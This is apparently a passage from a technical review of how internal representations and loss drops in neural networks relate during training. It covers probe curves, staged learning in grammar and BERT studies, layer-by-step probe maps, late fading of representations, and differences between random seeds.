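A probe curve that rises as the loss falls does not by itself show that the new representation lowered the loss. Whether the representation could have done so depends partly on how much it can reduce the loss.

### What a representation is worth in loss

Suppose that a feature helps the network predict a share $f$ of all tokens and saves an average of $\delta$ nats on each of them. The mean loss then falls by

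$$\Delta L = f\,\delta.$$

A feature that saves 1 nat on 1% of tokens lowers the mean loss by 0.01 nats, which noise can hide. If the losses on individual tokens have a standard deviation of 2.5 nats, the average over a batch of 64,000 independent tokens has a standard error of $2.5/\sqrt{64{,}000}$, or about 0.01 nats, which is as large as the feature's effect. On the 640 tokens in the batch that need the feature, however, the loss falls by 1 nat, with a standard error of about 0.1. Measuring only those tokens makes the change ten times larger relative to the noise. In general, if a fraction $f$ of tokens need the feature, the improvement is a factor of $1/\sqrt{f}$.

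Testing every checkpoint on the same tokens removes much of the sampling noise, but other features also lower the loss while a new one forms. If the other features lower it by 0.01 every 1,000 steps and the new one lowers it by 0.01 in total over 5,000 steps, the loss falls by 0.06 over those steps instead of 0.05.

Line breaks show how small $f$ can be. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens instead of characters, so it has to track how many characters are in the current line. Removing the directions that encode this count had a large effect on the loss only where the next token was a newline. Suppose that 1% of the training text is fixed-width and that one token in 16 of that text is a newline. If the count lowers the loss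 on each newline by 2 nats, it lowers the mean loss by only about 0.001 nats.

### Before, with, after or without a drop

The timing of a representation relative to a loss drop could follow any of four patterns.

| When the representation forms | What the curves look like | A possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Before the drop | The probe curve rises while the loss is flat | The network can't yet use the feature |
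| With the drop | Both change together | The network uses the feature as it forms |
| After the drop | The probe curve keeps rising while the loss looks flat | The remaining improvement saves little loss |
| Without a visible drop | The probe curve rises while the loss falls smoothly | The feature matters for few tokens |

A network can keep changing while its loss is flat. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained mainly shallow transformers on algorithmic tasks, where performance stalls for a long time and then improves suddenly. During the plateau, the networks often had an interpretable partial solution. They also tended to produce repetitive outputs, and their activations for different tokens became very similar.

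The smallest network with a plateau has two weights in a row, $u$ and $v$. It receives a number $x$, calculates $ux$ in its hidden unit and outputs $uvx$, and its target is $x$ itself. If $x$ has a variance of 1, half the average squared error is $\tfrac12(1-uv)^2$. When the two weights start equal, their product $s = uv$ follows

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = 2s(1-s).$$

The table follows the network when both weights start at 0.01.

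| Time | Product $s$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.005 | 0.495 |
| 3 | 0.039 | 0.462 |
| 4 | 0.230 | 0.297 |
| 5 | 0.688 | 0.049 |
| 6 | 0.942 | 0.002 |

By time 2 the product has grown about 54-fold, but the loss has fallen by only 1%. A probe on the hidden unit could recover $x$ at every time in the table, because it can multiply a faint signal by any amount. Real activations also contain other signals, so a probe would miss a very faint feature at first, but it might still detect it well before the loss dropped.

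The third pattern, in which a representation improves after the loss has stopped falling, can depend on the axis used to plot the loss. A linear axis would hide a slow late fall like the one in the Mess3 runs, so a study should plot excess loss on a logarithmic axis, where the data allow it, before concluding that this pattern occurred.

### A grammar with calculable plateaus

Parley (2026), in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, trained transformers on sentences from an artificial grammar and calculated what the loss should be at each stage of learning. A hidden symbol at the top of a tree produces two or three hidden symbols, each of those produces two or three more, and each of these produces two or three tokens. Each level has eight possible symbols. Every hidden symbol has 2 rules that produce pairs and 16 that produce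 triples, and uses the two kinds equally often. The tokens don't mark where one group ends and the next begins, so the hidden symbols are a world state that the network has to infer.

The networks learned to predict the last token of each sentence from the tokens before it. Parley tested them on 27-token sentences in which every symbol had produced a triple. Only about one in 8,000 sentences in the training mixture is of this kind, so success on them suggests that the network has learned the rules rather than recalling sentences.

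The first plateau comes from an ambiguity. The last three tokens may be a triple, or the last two may be a pair that happens to follow another group. About two tokens are possible under each reading. If $v = 8$ is the number of symbols and $g = 1/4$ is the share of all possible pairs and triples that the grammar allows, the losses before and after the network resolves the ambiguity are approximately

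$$L_{1a} \approx \ln(vg) + (1-g)\ln 2 = 1.21, \qquad L_{1b} \approx \ln(vg) = 0.69.$$

Knowing more rules narrows the choice further. Suppose that the wider context leaves $N_{k-1}$ candidates for the hidden symbol above the last triple. Between them they have $16N_{k-1}$ rules. One produced the actual triple, and the rest are spread over the other 511 possible triples, of which 7 share the two visible tokens and end differently. The expected number of candidates for the last token is therefore

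$$N_k = 1 + 7 \times \frac{16N_{k-1} - 1}{511}.$$

Starting from $N_1 = 2$, this gives 1.42 and then 1.30, whose logarithms are the approximate losses for the last two stages. A network that guessed evenly among the eight tokens would have a loss of 2.08. The formulas are approximations for large grammars, so the measured plateaus may differ somewhat from these values.

Parley saved a checkpoint from each stage and trained fresh linear probes at every layer to read three hidden symbols.

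| Stage | Checkpoint (step) | Approximate loss | What the prediction uses | Hidden symbol that has become readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 1,024 | 1.21 | The last few tokens, with pairs and triples confused | None of the three needed yet |
| 1b | 16,384 | 0.69 | The last triple, recognised as a triple | The one above tokens 22–24 |
| 2 | 262,144 | 0.35 | Two levels of rules | The one above tokens 19–21 |
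| 3 | 2,097,152 | 0.26 | All three levels of rules | The one above tokens 1–9 |

Parley attributes stage 1b to the network recognising the triple before the last one, which shows where the last group starts. Two allowed triples in a row are unlikely to occur by chance, so the last one is probably a real group. The probe results fit this explanation, because the symbol above tokens 22–24 became readable before the one above tokens 19–21.

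Each drop in loss is smaller than the one before, at about 0.52, 0.34 and 0.09, and the later stages take far more training to reach. The last drop is still visible because the test contains only sentences that need the whole grammar. It might be harder to see in the average loss over the varied training sentences.

The match between stages and hidden symbols is good evidence that the network's predictions and representations developed in the same order. It is weaker evidence about timing within a stage. Each checkpoint is 8 to 16 times further into training than the one before it, and comes from a stage that Parley had already identified in the loss curve. The probes show that a symbol became readable between two plateaus, but not whether this happened near the end of the first plateau, during the drop or after it. Parley also didn't remove any of the symbols from the activations, so the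 experiment doesn't establish that the predictions used them.

### Counting characters to the end of a line

*The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* (Chaudhari, presented at ICML 2026) includes the kind of removal test that the grammar study lacks. Chaudhari trained a small transformer to predict line breaks in synthetic fixed-width text. Partway through training, the network began to predict line breaks accurately, and at about the same time its activations for different character counts became ordered along a one-dimensional curve. Chaudhari describes this as a phase change and attributes it mainly to the new structure.

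Chaudhari then removed the subspace that encodes the count from the activations at different points in training. Early in training this had no effect. As the curve took shape, removing the subspace raised the loss by more and more and made the network less likely to predict a line break. This rules out the possibility that the network relied on the subspace from the start and the curve is only a tidier version of something it already used.

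If the directions came from the finished network, however, the early null result has the same weakness as a frozen probe. Another check is to compare the damage from removing these directions with the damage from removing random ones. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) did this for Llama-3.1-8B, whose average activations for successive character counts form a helix. Removing the three directions that contain most of the helix increased errors on line breaks, while removing random subspaces did not.

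Chaudhari also found signs that the network had been near a *saddle*, a point where the loss is almost flat in every direction but curves downwards in at least one. The changes to the attention weights were concentrated in a few directions, and a downward-curving direction temporarily appeared in the loss. Smaller starting weights slowed the phase change. In the two-weight network above, making the starting weights ten times smaller lengthens the plateau by about 2.3 units of time, while the rise of $s$ from 10% to 90% still takes 2.2 units. If the same holds for a character count or a board, the onset step depends partly on the size of the starting weights, which is unrelated to the data.

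### Syntax in BERT

These studies follow a line of research that began with grammar in ordinary language models. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained BERT, which predicts hidden words in a text rather than the next token. In fully trained BERT models, some attention heads focus on grammatical relations, such as that between a verb and its object. The researchers measured this structure by counting how often a word's strongest attention link connected it to the word it depends on grammatically.

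In all three seeds, the loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. The attention structure appeared abruptly at the beginning of the drop and levelled off while the loss was still falling. Later in the drop, the network began to choose the grammatical sentence more often from pairs that differ in one point of grammar. These changes were also abrupt on continuous measures, so a pass/fail threshold alone doesn't explain them.

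Chen and colleagues then added a term to the training loss that either penalised or rewarded attention between grammatically linked words, and compared the networks after 100,000 steps.

| Training | Loss on hidden words | Accuracy on grammar pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| Structure suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| Structure rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |
| Structure suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 |

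The suppressed networks did not show the usual breakthrough in grammatical ability, and their final loss was 0.25 higher, far more than the standard error of about 0.01. The attention structure, or something else the penalty disrupted, therefore contributed to the ordinary drop. But rewarding the structure also made the final loss much worse, so strengthening it does not always improve predictions.

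When the grammatical structure was suppressed, the loss dropped at around step 6,000, before the ordinary network's main drop. Chen and colleagues think that the network had found a different way to use context, which the grammatical structure normally displaces. Suppressing the structure briefly gave a slightly lower loss at 100,000 steps, although this advantage was no longer significant after longer training. Suppressing it for too long prevented it from forming abruptly, and removing the penalty that suppressed it in the middle of the early drop gave the worst networks.

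### Stages in the geometry of the loss

Chen and colleagues chose a feature in advance and looked for the moment when it appeared. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, instead divided training into stages without first choosing a feature. They used the *local learning coefficient*, which measures how precisely a network's weights have to be set to keep the loss low. If $V(\epsilon)$ is the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum, then for small $\epsilon$

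$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda},$$

leaving out a logarithmic factor, where $\lambda$ is the coefficient. For a single weight $w$ with loss $w^2$, $\lambda$ is 1/2, and for loss $w^4$ it is 1/4. Making the threshold $\epsilon$ a hundred times stricter shrinks the acceptable range of weights 10-fold in the first case and only about 3-fold in the second. A lower coefficient therefore means that more changes to the weights leave the loss almost unchanged.

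The theory behind the coefficient comes from Bayesian statistics, where after $n$ samples the favoured region of weights is roughly the one with the lowest value of

$$nL + \lambda \ln n,$$

where $L$ is the region's lowest loss. Suppose that one region has a loss of 0.50 and a coefficient of 10, and another has a loss of 0.49 and a coefficient of 50. The first is favoured until $n$ reaches about 43,000, after which the second takes over. The preference switches quickly even though nothing about either region has changed. Gradient descent isn't Bayesian inference, and Hoogland and colleagues use this result only as motivation.

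"The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning" estimated the local learning coefficient, a measure of how degenerate the loss landscape is around the current weights, throughout the training of a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters. It marked a new stage wherever the coefficient's curve flattened, which gave five stages. In the first, the model learned to predict from pairs of tokens, and in the second it learned common longer sequences. Attention heads that look at the previous token formed in the third stage, and induction heads, which depend on them, formed in the fourth. A transformer trained on regression problems also went through stages, and other random seeds gave similar divisions.

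This evidence shows that the geometry and the network often changed together. In theory, the estimator applies only at a minimum of the loss. The researchers used it throughout training, but they found that its estimates were stable. They also looked for matching changes in the network after finding the stages, which made them more likely to find some. They call their evidence for a fundamental link preliminary. Farrugia-Roberts, one of the researchers, later found that Mess3 networks improved smoothly instead of in clear stages, so stages may depend on the data as well as the method.

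### Jumps inside smooth loss curves

Much of this early work studied drops large enough to see in a loss curve. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that most transitions are too small to see there, so a smooth curve is no evidence that nothing formed. Research from 2025 and 2026 has therefore divided the loss into smaller pieces.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, followed the loss on individual tokens in a fixed validation set. They approximated each token's loss at step $n$ by

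$$\ell(n) \approx \ell_{\text{after}} + \Delta\left[1 - \sigma\big(\lambda(n-\tau)\big)\right],$$

where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The token's loss falls by $\Delta$ around step $\tau$, its *learning time*, and $\lambda$ (unrelated to the learning coefficient) determines how sharp the fall is. In the main experiment, they trained a network with 1.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens. Many tokens stayed at a high loss, dropped over a limited period and then stayed near a lower one. The same tokens dropped at similar times in three runs with different seeds.

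The average loss nevertheless fell smoothly, roughly as a power law, because the losses on different tokens dropped at different times. Suppose the share of tokens not yet learned at step $n$ is $n^{-0.5}$, which is 10% at step 100 and 1% at step 10,000. If every token's loss drops once by the same amount, the average loss above its final level shrinks in the same proportion, even though no token's loss falls gradually. Wang, Yang and colleagues found that the learning times and one typical drop shape were enough to reproduce how fast the average loss fell. The pattern held across more than 110 runs with different amounts of data and network sizes of up to 6 billion parameters.

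They then gave more weight to training samples whose tokens tended to drop in loss during a chosen period, and the validation loss fell 11% faster. This suggests that the learning times reflect something real about the data. However, an S-shaped curve has a centre even when it fits a gradual fall, so a learning time doesn't by itself show that a token's loss dropped suddenly. The method also identifies when the network learned to predict a token, but not what it learned.

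A single token can depend on several skills, and its loss may then fall in stages that blur together. To separate these stages, Kangaslahti and colleagues divided each token's loss among directions in weight space. They applied the method to the addition network and to a three-layer, 40-million-parameter network they trained on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions along which the average loss fell, 22 had at least one group of tokens with a simple grammatical description, such as the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. They found sudden changes along individual directions while the ordinary loss on the same tokens stayed smooth.

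Each of these hidden jumps is a drop in the part of the loss attributed to one direction. Changes along other directions can offset it, so the network's predictions may improve gradually throughout. Kangaslahti and colleagues also discarded tokens whose loss rose along a direction, which removed about 2,360 of the 5,000 answer digits on average in the addition experiment. This selects for falls, although it doesn't force them to be sudden. The method needs frequent checkpoints and a lot of computation, and they tested it only on small networks.

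A simpler approach is possible when the world state is known. In Othello, a program can identify the positions where a given disc's colour affects the next move. The loss on those positions could show when the network began to use that disc's colour, even if the average loss stayed smooth. Researchers would have to choose the positions before looking at the curves, because with thousands of possible groups of positions, the loss on some will drop at almost any step by chance.

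### From coincidence to cause

Suppose that a probe curve and a loss curve change together. The conclusion that the representation caused the drop requires at least four premises.

1. The representation formed no later than the drop.
2. The network was using the representation when the loss dropped.
3. Its use accounts for most of the drop.
4. Without the representation, the loss would not have dropped when it did.

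Coarse checkpoints are the main threat to the first premise. If the network was saved only on the plateaus before and after a drop, a representation that formed after the drop would look the same as one that formed before it. Training a new probe at each of several closely spaced checkpoints, and testing them all on the same inputs, would narrow the interval in which the representation could have formed. The researcher should also measure the loss on the tokens that need the feature, because the average loss may have dropped for another reason. Even the same order in every seed wouldn't show that the feature contributed to the drop, because a feature could reliably form before an unrelated drop.

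Testing the second premise, that the network uses the feature, requires removing the feature at each checkpoint. If the damage first appears when the loss begins to fall, as Chaudhari's results suggest for the character count, the network starts using the feature at the time of the drop. However, removal can overstate how much a network relies on a feature. Chen and colleagues point out that a network may not recover from the removal of a feature it no longer needs, because other parts have adjusted to its presence. Adding back the feature's average value after removal would keep the activations closer to their usual range, which would reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

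Loss accounting helps most with the third premise. In Parley's grammar, a network at the final stage has a loss of about 0.26, and one that has learned only two levels of rules has a loss of about 0.35. Removing what the final network learned about the third level should therefore raise its loss by roughly 0.09. If the loss rose to 1.5, the removal must have broken something else as well.

It is harder to attribute a loss drop to particular features when many form at once. Suppose a drop of 0.3 requires two features and neither helps without the other. Removing either one raises the loss by 0.3, so adding the two results gives 0.6, twice the actual drop. The researcher has to remove the features together as well as separately, and may have to conclude that the drop has no single cause. The drop that Chen and colleagues studied included at least two changes, the attention structure and the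 later gain in grammar.

The fourth premise, necessity, concerns what would have happened if the feature had not formed during training. Suppressing the feature during training can test this, but removing it from saved checkpoints can't. The test also has to rule out a shared cause. For example, an attention head that brings in earlier tokens might make the board state readable and also let the network copy common moves. If copying lowered the loss, the board representation and the loss drop would appear together even though the representation contributed nothing. Suppressing the whole head would prevent both, and would wrongly seem to confirm that the representation mattered.

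Chen and colleagues used a penalty to reduce attention between grammatically linked words, which also limited the non-grammatical information passing between them. A similar penalty on attention between unrelated words would show how much of the damage came from restricting attention in general. A network may also find a substitute for the suppressed feature, as theirs seems to have done. The loss could then drop at another time, and the experiment would show that the feature was necessary for the original drop but not for good predictions.

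Another way to test necessity is to change the data, as Edelman and colleagues did when they made single-token counts useless. A similar experiment could make a hidden variable useless for prediction, change the rest of the data as little as possible, and check whether the loss drop disappears.

The closest thing to a suppression experiment in board games is Rofin and colleagues' myopic training. It changed the training signal for every feature, so it can't isolate what the board representation contributes to the loss.

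## Movement between layers and late fading

A representation can become harder to read after it has formed. A falling probe score at one layer isn't enough to show this, because the variable may have become easier to read at another. To check, researchers can train a new probe at every layer of every checkpoint. Let $a(l,n)$ be the accuracy of the probe for layer $l$ after $n$ training steps. The table gives an invented *layer-by-step map* of these accuracies for three layers of a six-layer network.

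| Layer | Step 1,000 | Step 10,000 | Step 100,000 | Step 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 74% | 82% | 95% | 84% |
| 4 | 78% | 95% | 90% | 83% |
| 6 | 75% | 85% | 80% | 76% |

The map contains three different events.

- *Final-layer weakening* is a difference within one column. At step 10,000, accuracy falls from 95% at layer 4 to 85% at layer 6. This happens across the depth of one network, not over training.
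- A *shift of the best layer* is a change in where the highest score sits. It moves from layer 4 to layer 2 between steps 10,000 and 100,000.
- *Late fading* is a fall in the highest score itself, $\max_l a(l,n)$. It drops from 95% to 84% between the last two checkpoints.

A study that probed only layer 4 would report a loss of five points by step 100,000, even though a layer 2 probe now recovers the variable as well as the layer 4 probe once did. A study that reported only the highest score across layers would miss the shift. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) uses this highest score to test whether a network still encodes hidden grammar symbols after further training. This suits its question, because it detects the symbols if any layer keeps them, but it can't show whether they moved.

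Even the best single-layer probe can miss a variable that the network spreads over several layers, as happened with the beliefs about the XOR process. In *How Much is Left?* (2026), a probe on all layers of a fully trained language model predicted the remaining length of its answer better than a probe on any single layer. A claim of late fading therefore also needs a probe on all layers together.

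The best layer can also appear to move when nothing has changed. In the Othello network that Hazineh and colleagues trained, linear probes scored 99.1% after layer 5 and 99.5% after layers 6, 7 and 8, so a tiny difference between seeds or checkpoints could move the "best" layer by two. *Refit the Probe* (2026) instead takes the shallowest layer whose accuracy is within 0.5 points of the maximum, which here is layer 5.

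### Weaker scores in the last layers

The world-state representation weakens in the final layer of at least one network where it is well established. In the Othello-GPT of Li and colleagues, the nonlinear probe's accuracy on the board was 98.3% after the seventh layer and 95.4% after the eighth. The last layer has to produce scores for the next move and may not need to keep the whole board to do so.

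*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found a steeper drop in fully trained language models. One task lists relations such as "B is left of A" and asks where one object lies relative to another. Another gives a starting point and a series of movements and asks for the final coordinates. The model answers with a single letter. The researchers used linear probes to predict the relative position or the coordinates from each layer.

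In the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the R² for relative position peaked at 0.37 at layer 19 and fell sharply in the final layers. The R² for the coordinates followed the same pattern, although the paper gives its peak as 0.40 at layer 20 in one place and about 0.25 near layer 16 in another. Replacing activations with those from a prompt describing a different route changed the answers most at layers 14 to 18 and little at the final layers. The model probably uses the position in its middle layers and needs only the answer letter by the end.

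An and colleagues call these representations "transient" because the information fades from layer to layer as the model processes a prompt. The model's weights were the same throughout, so the result isn't evidence of fading late in training, and it doesn't show whether the last layers encoded position more clearly at an earlier checkpoint.

Their results can't show whether the best layer moves during instruction tuning. The best layer is listed as 31 for the base model and 19 for the tuned one, but Qwen2.5-7B has only 28 layers, so the first number must be wrong.

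Other variables stay readable up to the output. In *How Much is Left?*, the probe's error fell through the middle third of the network and stayed level through the upper third. For strings of nested brackets, *Refit the Probe* reports that probe accuracy rose to 99.0% over a network's last four blocks, while the damage from deleting a single probe direction fell from 46.29 to 0.67. A variable can become easier to read while editing it stops having much effect, perhaps because few layers remain to use it.

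The information that probes can read from a model's activations can also change within a single reply. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) probed a fully trained model that navigated a grid. Its activations preserved broader information about the grid before it reasoned about a move, but mostly encoded the next action afterwards. Checkpoint studies should therefore read activations at the same point in the text at every checkpoint.

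### Best layers during training

The best evidence that the pattern across layers changes during training comes from variables that are not world states. Ravulapalli and Chadha tracked how accurately probes on Pythia-1.4B could recover which word a prompt had paired with which item. Over seven checkpoints, the gap between the best layer's accuracy and the final layer's widened steadily to 0.317, with the final layer ending at about 0.38 and the best layer at about 0.70. The gap could have widened without the final layer losing accuracy, if other layers improved faster. The prompt stated the pairing, so the network had to remember it but not infer it.

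Fine-tuning, which is extra training on a particular task, had the opposite effect in a vision model. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) probed the model before and after fine-tuning. Before, the middle layers gave the best results on images that differed substantially from the original training images. Afterwards, accuracy rose steadily towards the final layers.

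Both results are consistent with the idea that the last layers come to encode whatever the training objective requires. A network trained to predict the next token would then keep variables that bear only indirectly on that token in its middle layers, and fine-tuning on one of those variables would bring that variable into the last layers. This explanation hasn't been tested directly in a network with a known world state. If it is right, researchers who track only the final layer could mistake its specialisation for the fading of a representation.

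Few studies of world states could have detected such a shift. Jin and Rinard averaged the activations over all layers, and Beckmann and colleagues chose their layers based on the finished taxi network. Parley came closest, with probes at every layer of the grammar networks, but used only four widely spaced checkpoints. The linear probes in *Probing Across Time* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) took a weighted sum of all the layers as input, so their scores can't show movement between layers either.

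### A Mess3 network trained for 100 million steps

The clearest case so far of a late change in a world-state representation comes from a single network that Farrugia-Roberts trained on Mess3 for 100 million steps, ten times as long as his sixteen main runs. Every 64 steps, he measured the error of a linear probe that predicted the beliefs from the final layer's activations.

The error fell roughly as a power law for about 30 million steps. By about 50 million steps it had started to rise, and it then began to level off. A researcher who stopped at 10 million steps would have seen only steady improvement.

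This is one run with one seed, so the upturn may not be typical. At the speed Farrugia-Roberts reports, a run of this length takes about 37 hours, and sixteen would take almost 600. He also probed only the final layer, so the upturn could be late fading, but the beliefs could equally have stayed clear, or become clearer, at an earlier layer. For this run he plots the probe error but not the excess loss, so the plot doesn't show whether the predictions got worse at the same time.

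### A toy model of the upturn

Farrugia-Roberts offers a simple explanation. If the network's activations are heading for an endpoint that differs slightly from the ideal belief representation, they may pass close to the ideal on the way and then move away from it.

Let $\gamma(n)$ be the activations after $n$ steps for a large fixed batch of sequences, treated as one point in a space of many dimensions. Let $\alpha$ be the endpoint and $\beta = \alpha + \delta$ the ideal. If the squared distance to the endpoint shrinks as a power law, $\|\gamma(n)-\alpha\|^2 = An^{-E}$, then the squared error against the ideal is

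$$\|\beta - \gamma(n)\|^2 = An^{-E} - 2(\gamma(n)-\alpha)\cdot\delta + \|\delta\|^2.$$

Early in training the first term is much larger than the others, so the error looks like a power law. Late in training only the last term remains, and the error levels off at $\|\delta\|^2$. The middle term can pull the error below that level for a while, which produces the dip.

A one-dimensional example shows the whole pattern. Suppose the endpoint is 0, the ideal is 0.01, and the activations are at $1/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ steps. The squared error is then $(0.01 - 1/\sqrt{n})^2$.

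| Step | Distance to the endpoint | Squared error against the ideal |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.0081 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.00047 |
| 2,500 | 0.02 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 40,000 | 0.005 | 0.000025 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.000081 |
| Limit | 0 | 0.0001 |

At step 10,000 the activations match the ideal, so the error is zero. They then keep moving towards the endpoint, and the error rises again, approaching 0.0001. The distance to the endpoint shrinks at every step, so the error can rise without any reversal in training.

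The dip depends on the direction of approach. If the activations started on the other side of the endpoint, the error would be $(0.01 + 1/\sqrt{n})^2$, which falls towards 0.0001 but never below it. In more than one dimension, the activations usually miss the ideal. If the path to the endpoint makes an angle of 60° with the line between the endpoint and the ideal, the error falls to 0.000075 at step 40,000 and then rises by a third. A large dip therefore requires a path that passes close to the ideal.

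Unlike the toy model, Farrugia-Roberts fits a new probe at every measurement, so a difference that a linear function can undo doesn't raise the error. For example, if training shifted the activations for all sequences by the same amount, the probe's constant term would correct for the shift. The gap $\delta$ must therefore stand for a change in the shape of the representation, such as a distortion that moves some sequences more than others.

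The toy model doesn't match the data quantitatively. When Farrugia-Roberts assumed a constant angle and fitted the other quantities, the fitted curve did not follow the measured one, and he suggests that the approach to the endpoint may not be a strict power law. He derived the model after seeing the upturn, so the upturn is no evidence for it. The levelling off is better evidence, because he predicted it before it appeared, but many other explanations would also imply that the error eventually stops rising.

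### Why the endpoint may differ from the ideal

The toy model depends on an explanation of why training would lead to anything other than the exact beliefs. Farrugia-Roberts points to *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations*, which describes how attention heads can only add up separate contributions from earlier tokens, while the exact update is recursive.

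The paper derives the belief that such a sum would produce. Let $\pi$ be the starting belief, $\eta^{(z)}$ the belief after seeing only the token $z$, and $T$ the table of probabilities for moving between hidden states. After $d$ tokens, the constrained belief is

$$\bar\eta = \pi + \sum_{s=1}^{d}\left(\eta^{(z_s)}\,T^{\,d-s} - \pi\right).$$

Each token contributes the correction that it would justify if it were the only evidence, and $T^{\,d-s}$ shrinks that correction as the token gets further back in the sequence. In the usual Mess3 process, an A raises the belief in state 1 by 0.517 and lowers the belief in each of the other states by 0.258, and each further step multiplies these changes by 0.85.

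| Tokens seen | Exact belief in states 1, 2, 3 | Constrained belief |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.850, 0.075, 0.075 | 0.850, 0.075, 0.075 |
| A, A | 0.975, 0.013, 0.013 | 1.289, −0.145, −0.145 |
| A, B | 0.355, 0.593, 0.052 | 0.514, 0.630, −0.145 |

The constrained beliefs add up to 1, but some of them are negative or greater than 1, so they can't be probabilities. The sum counts a second A almost as if the first had never occurred, whereas an ideal observer who is already 85% sure of state 1 learns little from it.

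The paper studied one-layer transformers trained on several versions of Mess3. Immediately after the attention layer, the activations formed a pattern close to the one this formula predicts, and the MLP then reshaped it to be close to the exact beliefs. The formula matched best when each state emitted its favoured token with a probability between 0.2 and 0.6. In the usual process this probability is 0.85, so the numbers in the table illustrate the restriction but probably don't match a real network's activations.

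An MLP of limited size can only approximate the bending that turns one pattern into the other, so some error should remain. However, the paper has no checkpoints and doesn't measure how this error changes during long training. Farrugia-Roberts hypothesizes that the error is linked to the upturn. This could be tested with a larger network, which should get closer to the exact beliefs and level off at a lower error. He lists the effect of network size as future work.

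The need to predict the next token might also pull the final layer away from an exact linear encoding of the beliefs. The softmax's input scores are a linear function of the final activations, apart from any rescaling, and they have to match the logarithms of the next-token probabilities. Beliefs in Mess3 are linear in the probabilities, not in their logarithms. If the final layer encoded only the correct logarithms, a linear probe would have a mean squared error of about 0.001 on the beliefs after two tokens. Shai and colleagues measured about 0.0004, so their network's final layer seems to have encoded the beliefs more accurately than its output required. If long training slowly removed this extra accuracy, the probe error would rise even while the predictions improved. Probing the earlier layers would help test this.

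### Transient structure in other networks

In one well-documented case, a network learns a behaviour and later loses it. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained networks on sequences of eight labelled images of characters followed by an unlabelled one. The network could find the right label either by copying it from an image of the same character earlier in the sequence, which is *in-context learning*, or by memorising each character's label, because the labels never changed during training.

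To test for copying, the researchers gave the characters random labels, so a network that relied on memorised labels would do no better than 50%. Accuracy on this test rose and later declined, while training loss kept falling. Memorisation gradually replaced copying, even though copying was enough to solve every training sequence. The pattern held for networks of several depths and for data built from word vectors instead of images. A penalty on large weights seemed to keep copying from fading.

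As with Mess3, the change did not appear in shorter runs. An earlier study in the same setting stopped after 500,000 steps, before accuracy on copying peaked, while Singh and colleagues trained for up to 50 million. Unlike the Mess3 work, Singh and colleagues measured the network's answers instead of probing its activations, and the labels are not a hidden state of any process. Their result shows that a network can replace one good solution with another as its loss falls, which makes the late fading of a world state more plausible but is not an example of it.

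Liu and colleagues saw less regular changes in RoBERTa, a model that predicts hidden words in text. They trained their own copy for a million steps and tested about 62 checkpoints. When the model had to choose between "not" and "really" in sentences such as "It was ___ hot, it was really cold", its accuracy rose quickly, fell for the rest of the first half of training, and rose again near the end. These scores also come from the model's answers, and the task tests knowledge of language. The linear probes for grammar made 97% of their improvement in the first fifth of the run, and Liu and colleagues describe that learning as stable.

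Ravulapalli and Chadha cite two 2026 studies of other temporary structures. In one, rules collapse after they emerge, and in the other, the geometry of word meanings forms early and then disappears. Farrugia-Roberts also co-wrote a 2025 study of temporary structure in transformers that solve regression problems.

An outdated probe can also make a representation seem to fade. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes fitted to a model that was still training fell to near chance within 1,500 more steps. Fitting a linear map, plus a constant, between the old and new activations restored their performance in all nine cases, so the information was still there. One training objective in the study did remove information, since newly fitted probes also lost accuracy. The model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error based on the loss, did not change. That objective acted directly on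 the activations, unlike next-token prediction, but the result shows that a network can lose information without any change in its loss.

In the taxi network, the share of intersections whose legal moves could be read exactly fell from 99.4% at step 10,000 to 98.8% at step 300,000. That difference is about 27 of 4,516 intersections in a single run, too small to count as fading. The XOR process would be a better test of fading than Mess3, because a network trained on it could stop encoding some of its beliefs in a readable form and still predict every token as well as possible.

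## Differences between random seeds

The late rise in Mess3 probe error appeared in a single run. Repeating such a run with new seeds can help show whether a representation forms in every run, and when it forms in the runs that develop it.

Runs that form a board representation late are easy to confuse with runs that never form one, because training has to stop somewhere. Suppose a network without a board representation has a 10% chance of forming one in each 1,000 steps. Every run would form one eventually, but about 35% would still lack it after 10,000 steps and about 0.5% after 50,000. A researcher who stopped at step 10,000 might conclude that a third of runs never form one, so it's safer to report those runs as "not formed by step 10,000".

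### Ten jumps that average to a ramp

Suppose probe accuracy on Othello squares jumps from 72% to 99% in a single step in each of ten runs, at step 1,000 in the first run, step 2,000 in the second, and so on up to step 10,000 in the tenth.

| Step | Runs that have jumped | Mean accuracy (%) | Standard deviation across runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 72.0 | 0 |
| 2,500 | 2 | 77.4 | 10.8 |
| 5,500 | 5 | 85.5 | 13.5 |
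| 8,500 | 8 | 93.6 | 10.8 |
| 10,500 | 10 | 99.0 | 0 |

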